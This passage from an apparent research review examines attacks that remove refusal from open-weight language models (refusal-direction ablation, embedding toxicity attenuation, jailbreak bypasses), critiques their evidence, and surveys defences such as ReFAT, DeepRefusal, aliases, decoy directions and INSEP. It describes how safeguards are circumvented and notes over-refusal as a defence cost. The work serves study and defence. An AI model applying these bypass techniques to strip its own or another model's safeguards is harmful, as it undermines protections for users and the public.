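Averaging can also hide serious errors, because a small increase in average loss might reflect either tiny changes throughout a text or a large change at one important token. Suppose that, on a correct 100-token answer, an edited model assigns the same probabilities as the original to 99 tokens but lowers the probability of the one token that contains the crucial number from 0.9 to 0.01. The average of −log p rises by only log(90)/100 = 0.045, and the perplexity by less than 5%. Increases this small are within the range that Arditi and colleagues found after ablation.

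### Measuring distance from the original model

Instead of asking whether text looks normal, researchers can ask how far the edited model has moved from the original. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the edited model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three first words are possible:

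| First word | Original model (p) | Edited model (q) | p log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| "The" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| "I" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence is 0.108 − 0.081 = 0.027. It is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. Researchers compute the divergence on harmless requests, where the edited model should behave like the original, to detect unwanted side effects.

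Many evaluations measure divergence only at the first token, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a response. But the two models could have zero divergence there, both beginning with "Twelve", and later give different totals, one right and one wrong.

Young compared this measure with one that covers whole responses. The original models answered 350 harmless requests, and each edited model then assigned probabilities to the tokens of those answers. The divergence is the average drop in log probability per token. It ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 in the main comparison, which means the edited models gave a typical token between 99.6% (e^−0.004) and 76% (e^−0.279) of its original probability.

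Divergence over whole responses predicted lost ability better than first-token divergence did. Across 56 edited models, its rank correlation with the change in capability test scores was −0.48, so models that diverged more tended to lose more ability. For first-token divergence, the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Young had chosen the edited models under a limit on first-token divergence, and the two largest losses of ability occurred within that limit. A small change in the first token therefore does not ensure that a model has kept its abilities. Even whole-response divergence leaves much of the loss unexplained.

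### Tests with checkable answers

Capability tests use questions with known answers, so they can measure what the other methods miss. Young used five tests: one of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, one of school mathematics, one of following precise instructions, and two of writing working computer programs. Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, as were most of the changes Arditi and colleagues found on knowledge and mathematics tests.

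Two models from a supplementary experiment lost much more. One, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, lost 53.0 points on one programming test, 33.6 on the other, 10.4 on instructions and 9.7 on knowledge. Its average loss over all five tests was 21.4 points, which implies that its school mathematics score hardly changed and that testing mathematics alone would have missed the other losses.

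More varied tests reduce this risk, but all such tests consist mostly of harmless questions that the original model would have answered anyway. They show whether the edit damaged general ability, but not how well the edited model answers requests that the original refused. Some tests also require very little text, so a model can correctly choose one of four letters even if it would start repeating itself after two paragraphs.

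A model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, depends on both its knowledge and its willingness to contradict the user. The lower scores that Arditi and colleagues found after ablation therefore don't show whether the edit affected the models' knowledge or their behaviour. A good score would also be little evidence that a model can solve a technical problem.

### The accuracy cost of bypassing refusal

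To measure how well a model answers requests it used to refuse, researchers need questions that are safe to ask, easy to mark and normally refused. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) created such questions by making models refuse ordinary ones. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder ones.

Researchers made models refuse in three ways. For Llama 3.1 models, they either wrote a system prompt that forbade the subject being tested or fine-tuned the model on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's existing safety training and reworded mathematics problems to involve dangerous things, such as adding up bombs. As a control, they prepared versions with equally odd but harmless objects, such as unicorns, to help separate the effect of bypassing refusal from the effect of strange wording.

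The team then applied eight ways to bypass refusal and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

Accuracy after the bypass counts only questions that the model answered, so a bypass that often fails doesn't automatically have a high tax. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The largest reported loss is 92% of normal accuracy, which would leave about 8% of the model's answers correct.

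That loss came from a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Rewriting might change the problem, so an answer marked wrong could be correct for the rewritten version. To try to prevent this in another rewriting method, the researchers told the second model to keep the essential information unchanged, but that method also caused one of the largest drops in accuracy on school mathematics. By contrast, accuracy barely fell when they added an instruction to answer, showed the model many examples of answered questions, or fine-tuned it to answer again.

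These mild cases show that making the models refuse had not destroyed their ability. The loss came from particular bypasses. Bypasses that often succeeded did not consistently reduce accuracy more or less than those that rarely did, so attack success rates don't indicate which bypasses produce useful answers. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the unicorn questions.

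The size of the tax also depends on the type of test. The 70-billion-parameter model normally answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right, which is a tax of only (79.2 − 25) / 79.2 = 68%. In mathematics, where the model has to supply a number, the tax can approach 100%. The 92% tax came from the worst combination of method and test, so it isn't typical of bypassing refusal.

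### Whether the cost shrinks in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found a similarly high tax for most bypasses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so larger models were not clearly better protected. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about more recent models. These Anthropic researchers tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Most of the bypasses came from people who had tried to defeat the safeguards of deployed models. Nineteen of the 28 encoded the request in some way, while others used role-play or misleading instructions.

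Averaged over bypasses and tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points). On most of the tests, Opus 4.6 did nearly as well under a bypass as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did without one. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the most effective automated attack.

Much of the improvement seems to come from being able to read disguised requests. A model must decode the text before it can work on the problem, and Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. In a check of transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79).

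Losses also tended to be larger on questions that require more reasoning. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that depended least. With only five tests, the pattern could have another cause, such as the length of the questions. But in a preliminary experiment with a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average under some of the bypasses. Losses on longer work may therefore be larger than the small losses on multiple-choice questions.

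The two studies used different methods as well as different models. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed transformations to each question, whereas the most damaging methods in the earlier study used another language model to rewrite the request. To imitate a determined attacker, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each bypass and test. Their questions were harmless, and the models had no particular reason to refuse them. They measured how much a disguise interferes with solving a problem, and they assume that the loss would be similar for harmful requests.

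Their results still make it risky to treat poor answers as a safeguard. The average loss was small in the most capable model, and an attacker can choose the bypass with the smallest loss. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe. They studied only Claude models, so the trend may not hold for other model families.

### Bypassing refusal with prompts and with internal changes

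Almost all the evidence on the jailbreak tax comes from methods that change only the prompt, including all 28 in the Claude study. Of the eight methods in the earlier study, only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and its jailbreak tax was low. Neither study tested ablating or attenuating a refusal direction.

Ablation may harm a model's performance less than disguising or rewriting a request, which makes the model do extra work or changes the problem. An ablated model receives the original question in plain language. But ablation is a permanent edit, so it affects every response, including responses to requests the model never refused, while a prompt affects only one conversation. The losses on Young's programming tests are an example of this kind of damage, which a study of prompts could not have revealed.

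Researchers could measure directly how much ablation impairs a model by making it refuse mathematics, suppressing the resulting refusal direction, and marking its answers. Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from tasks where success is easier to check than the quality of a harmful explanation. Young cites a 2026 study by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

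## How strong is the evidence from the toxicity-attenuation study?

Most of the experiments so far changed activations in a model's layers. In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead weakened harm-related components of the input embeddings, before the first layer. (*Which Words a Model Fears*, the study of single words discussed earlier, is by a different Zhang.) They report that five open-weight chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters then complied with 88.61% of harmful requests on average, and that the text stayed coherent. Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique, so the study's own measurements are the only evidence for its claims.

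### Fifty refused words and fifty answered ones

The study begins with a test on one model, Llama-2 7B. The team wrote a request for a tutorial with one blank, then collected 50 words for the blank that made the model refuse and 50 that made it answer. They reduced each word's 4,096 numbers to 50, keeping the combinations along which the words vary most. They then used these to train a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is set to leave the widest gap between two groups. The classifier was 97.5% accurate.

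The paper doesn't state whether the team measured this accuracy on words used to train the classifier. A score of 97.5% can't come from all 100 words, because each word would count for a whole percentage point. It could be 39 correct out of 40, or 78 out of 80. If the team trained on 60 words and tested on the other 40, one mistake is a good result, although a sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 87%. If the 80 were training words, the figure measures only how well the classifier fits its training examples.

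### How easily a plane separates 100 points

A good fit to the training words would mean very little here, and a theorem from the 1960s shows how little. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a plane can divide a set of points into two groups. ("Plane" here means a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, so a line on a sheet of paper.) The points must be in general position, which on paper means that no three lie on a line. For N such points in d dimensions, some plane reproduces the following share of all possible two-way labellings without a mistake:

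share = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)] / 2^(N−1)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four points on paper, the share is (1 + 3 + 3) / 8 = 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

For 100 words in 50 dimensions, the sum runs from C(99, 0) to C(99, 50). The full series up to C(99, 99) adds up to 2^99 and is symmetric, so its first 50 terms make up exactly half. The next term, C(99, 50), adds another 8%:

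share = 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58

If a coin toss decided whether each of the 100 words was labelled "harmful", a plane could separate the "harmful" words from the rest perfectly in 58% of cases. An accuracy of 97.5% allows a mistake or two, so random labels would reach it even more often.

The separation also holds in the original 4,096 dimensions, as Zhang and colleagues note, but so would any other division of the words. When N is no greater than d + 1, the share of separable labellings is 100%, so a plane in that space could also separate the first 50 words in alphabetical order from the last 50. Zhang and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a defence meant to disrupt the separation by subtracting the average embedding from every input and rescaling the results to equal length. The same fact undercuts this defence, because a hundred rescaled points in general position are still separable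 in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Cover also calculated how often a new point would be ambiguous, meaning that some of the planes that divide the training points correctly put it on one side and others put it on the other. For 100 training points in 50 dimensions with random but separable labels, his formula gives a probability of 0.50 / 0.58, or 86%. He warned that this leaves out the tendency of real categories to bunch together, as words for crimes and weapons probably do. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the classifier failed, only that we can't tell from its accuracy on the training words whether it succeeded.

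### What separates the two lists

The team also ran a test that doesn't have this weakness. They reduced the embeddings to three dimensions and had a program sort them into two clusters without seeing the labels. The clusters matched the labels with an adjusted Rand index of 0.813, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. That corresponds to about 95% of the words in the right cluster. (The published list of neutral words has 53 entries, because three words occur twice. An index of 0.813 is what five misplaced entries out of 103 would give, so the repeats probably stayed in the data.)

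The two lists therefore differ in their embeddings, but they differ in more than harm. The refused words include "murder", "malware" and "extortion", while the answered words are mostly pleasant abstractions, such as "joy", "wisdom", "gratitude" and "forgiveness". The paper gives "cake" and "bike" as examples of neutral words, but neither is on the list. A program that had learned to tell unpleasant words from pleasant ones would separate the lists just as well. Unpleasant but harmless words, such as "funeral" and "headache", would have helped to distinguish these explanations, as XSTest did for the classifiers that Wang and colleagues examined.

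A hundred hand-picked words are too few to establish that embeddings carry information relevant to refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* supports this better because its regression on input embeddings covered tens of thousands of words.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that refusal follows a threshold in the embedding. They measured each word's distance from the classifier's plane, counting the harmful side as positive. Refused words averaged +0.133 and answered words −0.110. Above +0.025 the model consistently refused, below −0.025 it fully complied, and in between its response depended on context.

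This evidence is close to circular. The team chose the words by whether the model refused them and trained the classifier on the same distinction, so distance from the plane was bound to line up with refusal. A real test would measure the distance of new words first and then check whether the model refuses them. It would also put the words in more than one sentence, since a word's effect on refusal depends on its context. A threshold for single words also can't explain Claude's refusal to write the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement.

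### How a response came to count as a success

The main experiment used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. Success rates ranged from 84.81% for a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to 95.19% for Gemma 2 9B. With 520 requests, the standard error for each model is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so the sample is large enough.

The scoring is a greater concern, because GPT-4o both guided the attempts and scored the outcome. It guided up to 50 attempts at each request by labelling each response as a refusal, a change of topic or a valid answer. It then scored the outcome from 1 to 10 under separate instructions. Only a 10 counted as a success, a strict standard that should exclude most evasive or partial answers.

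However, repeated attempts give a judge more chances to accept a bad response. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad responses and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of 50 bad responses is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The final scoring should catch some of these mistakes, but a model that has misjudged a response once may well do so again.

The headline rate is therefore the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. It was 60.96% with a limit of 20 attempts, 77.31% with 30, and 90.10% with 70. Anyone who has downloaded a model can try 50 times, so the rate is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but a poor measure of how reliably a weakened embedding prevents refusal. The paper also reports that about 78% of cases succeeded within the first ten attempts, which can't be true of the same runs if only 60.96% succeeded within 20.

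The team tried four other ways of guiding the attempts.

| Guide | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.61% |
| Llama 3.2, three billion parameters | 66.08% |
| Phrase matching | 36.00% |
| Sentence similarity | 16.23% |

The guide determines when to stop and what to try next, so each of the table's five rows comes from different responses. GPT-4o apparently did the final scoring for every row. The lower rows therefore show that a poor guide finds fewer successes, and 36.00% is not a more sceptical estimate for the same responses. Phrase matching was an especially poor guide because its list of refusal phrases includes "creativity", "positivity" and "awesome coffee".

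The DeepSeek row is the most informative because the rate fell by only 3 points when a different model guided the attempts, so the result doesn't depend much on GPT-4o approving its own choices. DeepSeek-R1 did better on two of the five models, contrary to the paper's claim that GPT-4o won on all of them. None of the rows tests the final scoring. The study reports no human labels or second scorer, and we can't assume that GPT-4o accurately identifies correct technical answers to harmful requests.

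The study also lacks two controls. It compares the attack with five others but not with the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how many of the 520 requests those models would have answered anyway. The team also didn't try random changes of the same size with the same 50 attempts. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from weakening harm-related components and how much comes from disturbing the embeddings until an attempt succeeds. Other researchers have made this comparison for refusal directions in activations and found that random directions had far less effect.

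### Whether the competing methods had equal chances

The best competing method succeeded on 77.27% of requests, 11.34 percentage points below Zhang and colleagues' method. Two other methods, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 58.27% and 58.04%.

For the two rewriting methods, the team used a Llama model with three billion parameters to write the prompts and GPT-4o only to evaluate them. The success rate of the team's own method fell to 66.08% when the same small Llama model served as the guide. Writing prompts and judging responses are different tasks, but a stronger model for writing prompts would presumably have helped the competing methods too.

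Another competing method also alters embeddings, but it aims only to make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement. Its success rate ranged from 41.92% to 89.23% across models. The team's examples show that a model can produce the phrase and then refuse, or get stuck repeating a few words. Some of these cases might have succeeded if a judge had rejected the response and triggered another attempt.

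The new method's lead also depends on how many attempts it gets. With 30 attempts, its rate of 77.31% is practically the same as the best competitor's, and with 20 it is well below. The paper doesn't compare all the methods at an equal number of judged attempts, so the lead may partly reflect the new method getting more of them.

Chance could also account for much of the lead. The method starts from a random point, and the team found that the success rate varied by 12.4% across random seeds. They call this a variance, but don't say whether they mean a range, a standard deviation or something else, or whether 88.61% is an average over several seeds. If they mean a range of 12.4 points, one lucky seed could produce the 11.34-point lead, or the 10.38-point gap between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

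The same uncertainty affects the tests against defences. The team tried their method on models with three kinds of added protection.

| Added protection | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.61% |
| Further fine-tuning with 300 safety examples | 77.39% |
| Random changes to the prompt's characters, with pooled responses | 60.15% |
| Protective text placed before the prompt | 49.08% |

The fine-tuning lowered the rate by 11.22 points, again less than the reported variation between seeds, so it is unclear whether it helped. The protective text cut the rate by almost half. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence of their method's resilience, but it also resembles the Llama-2 result, where the system prompt restored many refusals after ablation. Someone who controls the model can leave out either the protective text or the system prompt.

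### What "coherence preserved" rests on

The paper's abstract says that the method preserves "linguistic coherence", but the study has no general measure of fluency, such as perplexity. The best evidence of coherence is indirect. A response had to be clear and detailed to score 10, so the successful responses were probably readable. To assess the models more broadly, the team relied on two capability tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't write any text in that test.

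| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53.61 → 46.88 | 68.10 → 61.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.35 → 37.70 | 57.59 → 50.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.18 → 54.71 | 68.09 → 63.15 |
| Vicuna 13B | 62.79 → 58.75 | 78.19 → 72.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.83 → 49.57 | 72.01 → 56.95 |
| Average loss | 5.63 | 7.77 |

These losses are substantial. Gemma 2, which had the highest attack success rate, lost 15.06 points on MMLU, about a third of its advantage over guessing, which scores 25. The change to Llama-2 7B's embeddings lowered its scores by 6.31 points on MMLU and 6.73 on TruthfulQA, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction lowered them by 0.7 and 3.7.

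The paper compares these losses with those from a competing attack that fine-tunes the model, which lowered scores by an average of 6.10 points on TruthfulQA and 9.49 on MMLU. The new method's losses appear slightly smaller on average, but on Gemma 2 its MMLU loss was much larger than the 3.58 points lost with fine-tuning.

The damage is plausible even though the team changed only 3.2% of the input tokens in these tests, because each question contains many tokens. If a question has 60 tokens and each has a 3.2% chance of being changed, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.968^60, or 86%. In practice the changes would cluster in certain questions. A single word can also decide the answer to a question about law or medicine. The paper doesn't break down the scores by subject, so readers can't check whether the losses fall mainly on questions that mention harm. It also doesn't report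 how strongly the team weakened the embeddings in these tests, which presumably affects the damage.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low share of changed tokens to the method's 97.5% "precision" in recognising harmful words, but this figure is the accuracy from the word experiment. Precision is the share of flagged words that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful words are. If 7 of 1,000 words in exam questions are harmful, and a classifier correctly identifies 97.5% of both harmful and harmless words, it flags about 7 harmful words and 25 harmless ones. That is 3.2% of the text, as in the study, but the precision is only 22%. The true numbers may differ, but a low share of changed tokens is compatible with most of the changes being mistakes.

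The unmodified models' high MMLU scores raise another doubt. Llama-2 7B chat scores 68.10 here, but Arditi and colleagues measured 47.5 for the same model and only 63.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, scores 78.19 here, close to the 79.9 they measured for Llama-3 70B. Different prompts, scoring rules or question selections can shift MMLU results, but the paper doesn't explain the gap of more than 20 points for Llama-2 7B. The before-and-after comparison can still be valid if both measurements used the same procedure, but it is hard to know what a loss of 7.77 points means when the starting scores are so far from other published ones.

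### When a bomb becomes Bombay

The method failed when the team weakened the embedding of "bomb" by too much or too little. With too much weakening, the model stopped refusing, but instead of answering a question about bombs, it wrote about Bombay Sapphire, a brand of gin, and gave a martini recipe. With too little, the model still refused.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, that the first tracks harm, and that the model reads each embedding as the nearest known word. "Bomb" is at (5, 4) and "Bombay" is at (1, 4.5). Lowering the first coordinate of "bomb" by 1 gives (4, 4), which is closer to "bomb" (1 away) than to "Bombay" (3.0 away). Lowering it by 3 gives (2, 4), which is closer to "Bombay" (1.1 away) than to "bomb" (3 away). If the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3.5, it will answer a question about bombs only when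 the reduction is between 1.5 and about 2. Changing the harm coordinate alone can change which word the model reads, because being dangerous is part of what distinguishes a bomb from a city.

In this sense, harm signals and meaning are entangled. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to leave everything except harm intact, but they concede that linear changes alone have trouble separating harm from meaning. The losses on ordinary exam questions also suggest entanglement. Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, so there may be a cleaner separation that this method didn't find.

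A second kind of failure was rarer, occurring in about 14 of 2,000 cases (0.7%). When asked to teach people to evade taxes, a model continued the pattern of the request instead of answering it. It produced a string of instructions with the same structure but a different purpose, such as teaching people to file correctly and to keep accurate records.

Both failures fit the earlier prediction that a model with a weakened input may answer a milder question than it received. They also cast some doubt on the successes, because a judge can easily reject an answer about gin but would find it harder to spot one that has drifted only slightly. Such drift isn't limited to embeddings. Arditi and colleagues give an example in which an ablated Gemma 7B responded to a request about a bomb with a list of ingredients suited to a bath bomb, and a search for refusal phrases counted the response as a non-refusal.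 Questioning the altered model about the request, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help show how often the new method causes drift.

The evidence for entanglement is also incomplete. A large enough change to an embedding will make it represent something else, even if the change has nothing to do with harm. If random changes of the same size also turned "bomb" into "Bombay", the drift would reflect the size of the change rather than a link between harm and meaning. The random control missing from the success rates would settle this question too.

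## Can a model be trained so that refusal survives?

Developers who publish a model's parameters can't control what people do with them, so a defence against ablation has to be built into the parameters. Attackers usually estimate the refusal direction by difference of means, and usually make the ablation permanent by editing the parameters, which practitioners call abliteration. A defender can train the model to refuse without using that direction, make attackers find the wrong direction, or shrink the difference in means until it is little help in finding the right one. A defender can also make harmful answers hard for the model to produce even when it doesn't refuse.

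Developers have to apply any such defence before they first release the model, because anyone who has the undefended original can ablate that instead. Truong (2026) stresses this for one method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, but the same reason applies to all of them.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that defeat a model and then train the model to handle them. For language models, finding a single attack can take thousands of model evaluations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, looked for a substitute that needs less computation. They measured how four kinds of jailbreak shift the activations of harmful requests in three models, and found that the shifts tended to point away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component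 along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Ablating the refusal direction therefore imitates much of what jailbreaks do inside a model, without requiring anyone to write one.

Their method, ReFAT, ablates the direction on harmful requests during training and adjusts the parameters to make refusal probable anyway:

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x with the refusal direction ablated, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

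Here y is a refusal. The formula is the same as for ordinary refusal training, except that the model's clearest signal of harm has been removed, so training can lower the loss only by basing refusal on other signals. ReFAT recomputes the direction during training, so that a slight shift in the refusal signal isn't enough to avoid ablation. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made all three models more robust to a range of attacks while preserving general capabilities. Young, summarising the same work, reports that it cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%.

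Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, present DeepRefusal, a method that ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. Refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. In a test with 100 harmful requests, attacks succeeded more often when the team placed longer harmful text at the start of the response. They therefore also train the model to refuse after a harmful opening. They report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

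Xie and colleagues compute the direction only once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. The trained model might therefore refuse along a new direction that an attacker could find in the same way. In a study Young cites, adversarial safety training similarly moved refusal to an earlier layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, but refusal still occupied only a few dimensions.

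*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the attacker's ablation during training. Each training step finds the ablation that makes harmful answers most probable, then makes those answers less probable in the ablated model. ART is designed to complement defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. One such defence, TAR, simulates that fine-tuning during training. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1 8B.

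| Defence | After ablation | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| TAR | 83.0% | 50.4% |
| ART | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR and ART | 67.0% | 43.0% |

The rates after ablation are high partly because a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 different edits succeeded. ART stopped about a third of these attacks but gave no protection against fine-tuning. In a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, it lowered ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

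The result for TAR depended heavily on the set-up. In another experiment by the same team, with the same model and requests, ablation succeeded on 26% of requests rather than 83%. But the version of TAR in that experiment scored 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may have come from lost ability.

### Spreading refusal over a longer explanation

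Labunets' results suggest that repeated openings help concentrate refusal along one direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, instead train models on full responses that explain why the request is unacceptable. This spreads the refusal signal over many tokens, so it should be harder to remove by suppressing a single direction.

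In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training with extended refusal limited the drop in refusal rates after ablation to at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% for models without the extra training. But Brugere and colleagues note that the evaluation covers only attacks based on the standard difference of means, so it doesn't show how well the method works against an attacker who adapts to it.

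### Disrupting the states that lead to harmful text

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, acts on the harmful answer rather than the refusal. Developers retrain the model so that activations that would normally lead to harmful text move elsewhere, which should make the answer break down even if the model has started to comply. In latent adversarial training (LAT), developers search for activation changes that cause harmful behaviour and train the model to behave safely despite them. ReFAT is similar, but its developers assume that the damaging change lies along the refusal direction instead of searching for it.

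Other teams got conflicting results when they tested how well rerouting withstands ablation. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that models trained with rerouting, LAT or ReFAT keep refusing after standard ablation. Truong found that rerouting made practically no difference. On a scale where higher scores mean more refusal, ablated Gemma-2 9B scored −16.02 with rerouting and −16.01 without it, and ablated Llama-3 8B scored 5.54 with rerouting and 5.69 without it.

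Truong's score may miss part of the benefit, because a model can fail to produce a harmful answer without refusing. Xie and colleagues report that rerouting tends to produce gibberish, which is useless to an attacker but also a poor response for a user who needs a clear refusal.

### Disguising the direction

Truong's own defence, AMRA, edits the parts of the model that write the refusal signal so that they write random "aliases" instead. It also edits the parts that read the signal so that they respond to the aliases as they did to the original. The model should then behave as before, while an attacker who compares activations gets a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

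| Model | Refusal score before ablation | After ablation, no defence | After ablation, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | −1.31 |

The "before" scores are for the undefended models. Ablation affected undefended Llama much less than undefended Gemma, so Llama was the easier test. The aliases recovered most of Gemma's lost refusal score, but Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Llama's accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

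Muhamed and colleagues' decoy direction optimization (DDO) adds a false signal instead of disguising the real one. It makes harmful requests trigger a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (5, 0), where the first coordinate is the refusal component. A decoy of 20 along the second coordinate changes the difference to (5, 20), whose unit vector is (0.24, 0.97). Ablating that direction from an activation that doesn't contain the decoy leaves 94% of its refusal component (1 − 0.24² ≈ 0.94).

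The decoy would fail to protect refusal if it were always four times as large as the refusal signal. Every harmful activation would then differ from a harmless one by some multiple of (5, 20), and ablation would remove the whole difference, including the refusal part. In DDO, a large refusal component produces a decoy roughly proportional to its square, so the ratio varies. The team proves a limit on how closely the attacker's direction can match the refusal direction, but this example shows that a poor match doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, so the evidence for DDO has to come from its experiments.

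In those experiments, DDO greatly reduced the success of simple attacks but was much less effective against attackers who adapt. Standard ablation succeeded on 85% of harmful requests with undefended Llama-3 8B and on 1.8% with DDO. The rate with DDO stayed below 10% in six model families. An automated search for the most effective edit succeeded on 88.7% of requests without the defence and 18% with it. But when the attacker repeatedly estimated and removed new directions, the worst-case rate with DDO reached 65%, compared with 58% for the best defence that requires training. DDO does not retrain the original parameters, and each run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor.

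### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the defence developed by Brugere and colleagues, tries to remove the difference that attackers measure. It starts from the activations' components along the difference-of-means direction and calculates how well they separate the two groups:

separability = (gap between the averages)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

If the averages are 5 apart and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 25 / 2 = 12.5. Reducing the gap to 0.5 lowers separability to 0.125. The model can't lower it by making all its activations smaller. Halving them, for example, would give a gap of 2.5 and variances of 0.25, so separability would still be 12.5.

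INSEP repeatedly selects the requests that are currently easiest to separate and adjusts the model to make them overlap. It also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, whereas concept erasure would remove the information that refusal depends on. Finally, it trains the model to refuse even when its response begins with words of agreement.

In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, training removed the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the direction that attackers estimate. Before training, a random harmful request had a larger component along this direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards, this happened 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. But a different direction still separated the two groups with a score of 99.9%. This is possible because even a tiny gap between the groups' averages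 can separate them if activations within each group hardly vary along that direction.

The team then ablated this better separator to check whether attackers could use it instead. A classifier scored harm from 0 to 1 by how far a response complied with a forbidden request. Ablating the separator raised harm to 0.395 in the undefended model but only to 0.036 in the INSEP model. The defended model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it keeps refusing even when the clearest linear signal of that difference is removed.

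### When a broken model scores as safe

Because gibberish and evasive answers count as harmless, a defence can appear to work by damaging the model. Brugere and colleagues give several examples. LAT reduced the harm score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to about 0.003, but the model then refused about 87% of harmless requests. Gemma-2 2B with aliases scored about 0.007, but it answered the question directly only 17% of the time. Mistral 7B with rerouting scored 0.011, but only 62% of its responses were coherent.

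They therefore combine harm with the quality of ordinary responses in one composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score retained

Harm is the average over all attacks. Directness is the share of responses that make a real attempt to answer the question. The share of the MMLU score retained is capped at 1, so a defence gets no credit for raising the score. Because the formula uses only the lowest behavioural score, a model can't make up for incoherent answers by rarely refusing harmless requests.

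The scores for Qwen2.5 7B show the effect.

| | INSEP | Aliases | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.504 |
| Coherence | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.990 |
| Directness | 0.995 | 0.527 | 0.987 |
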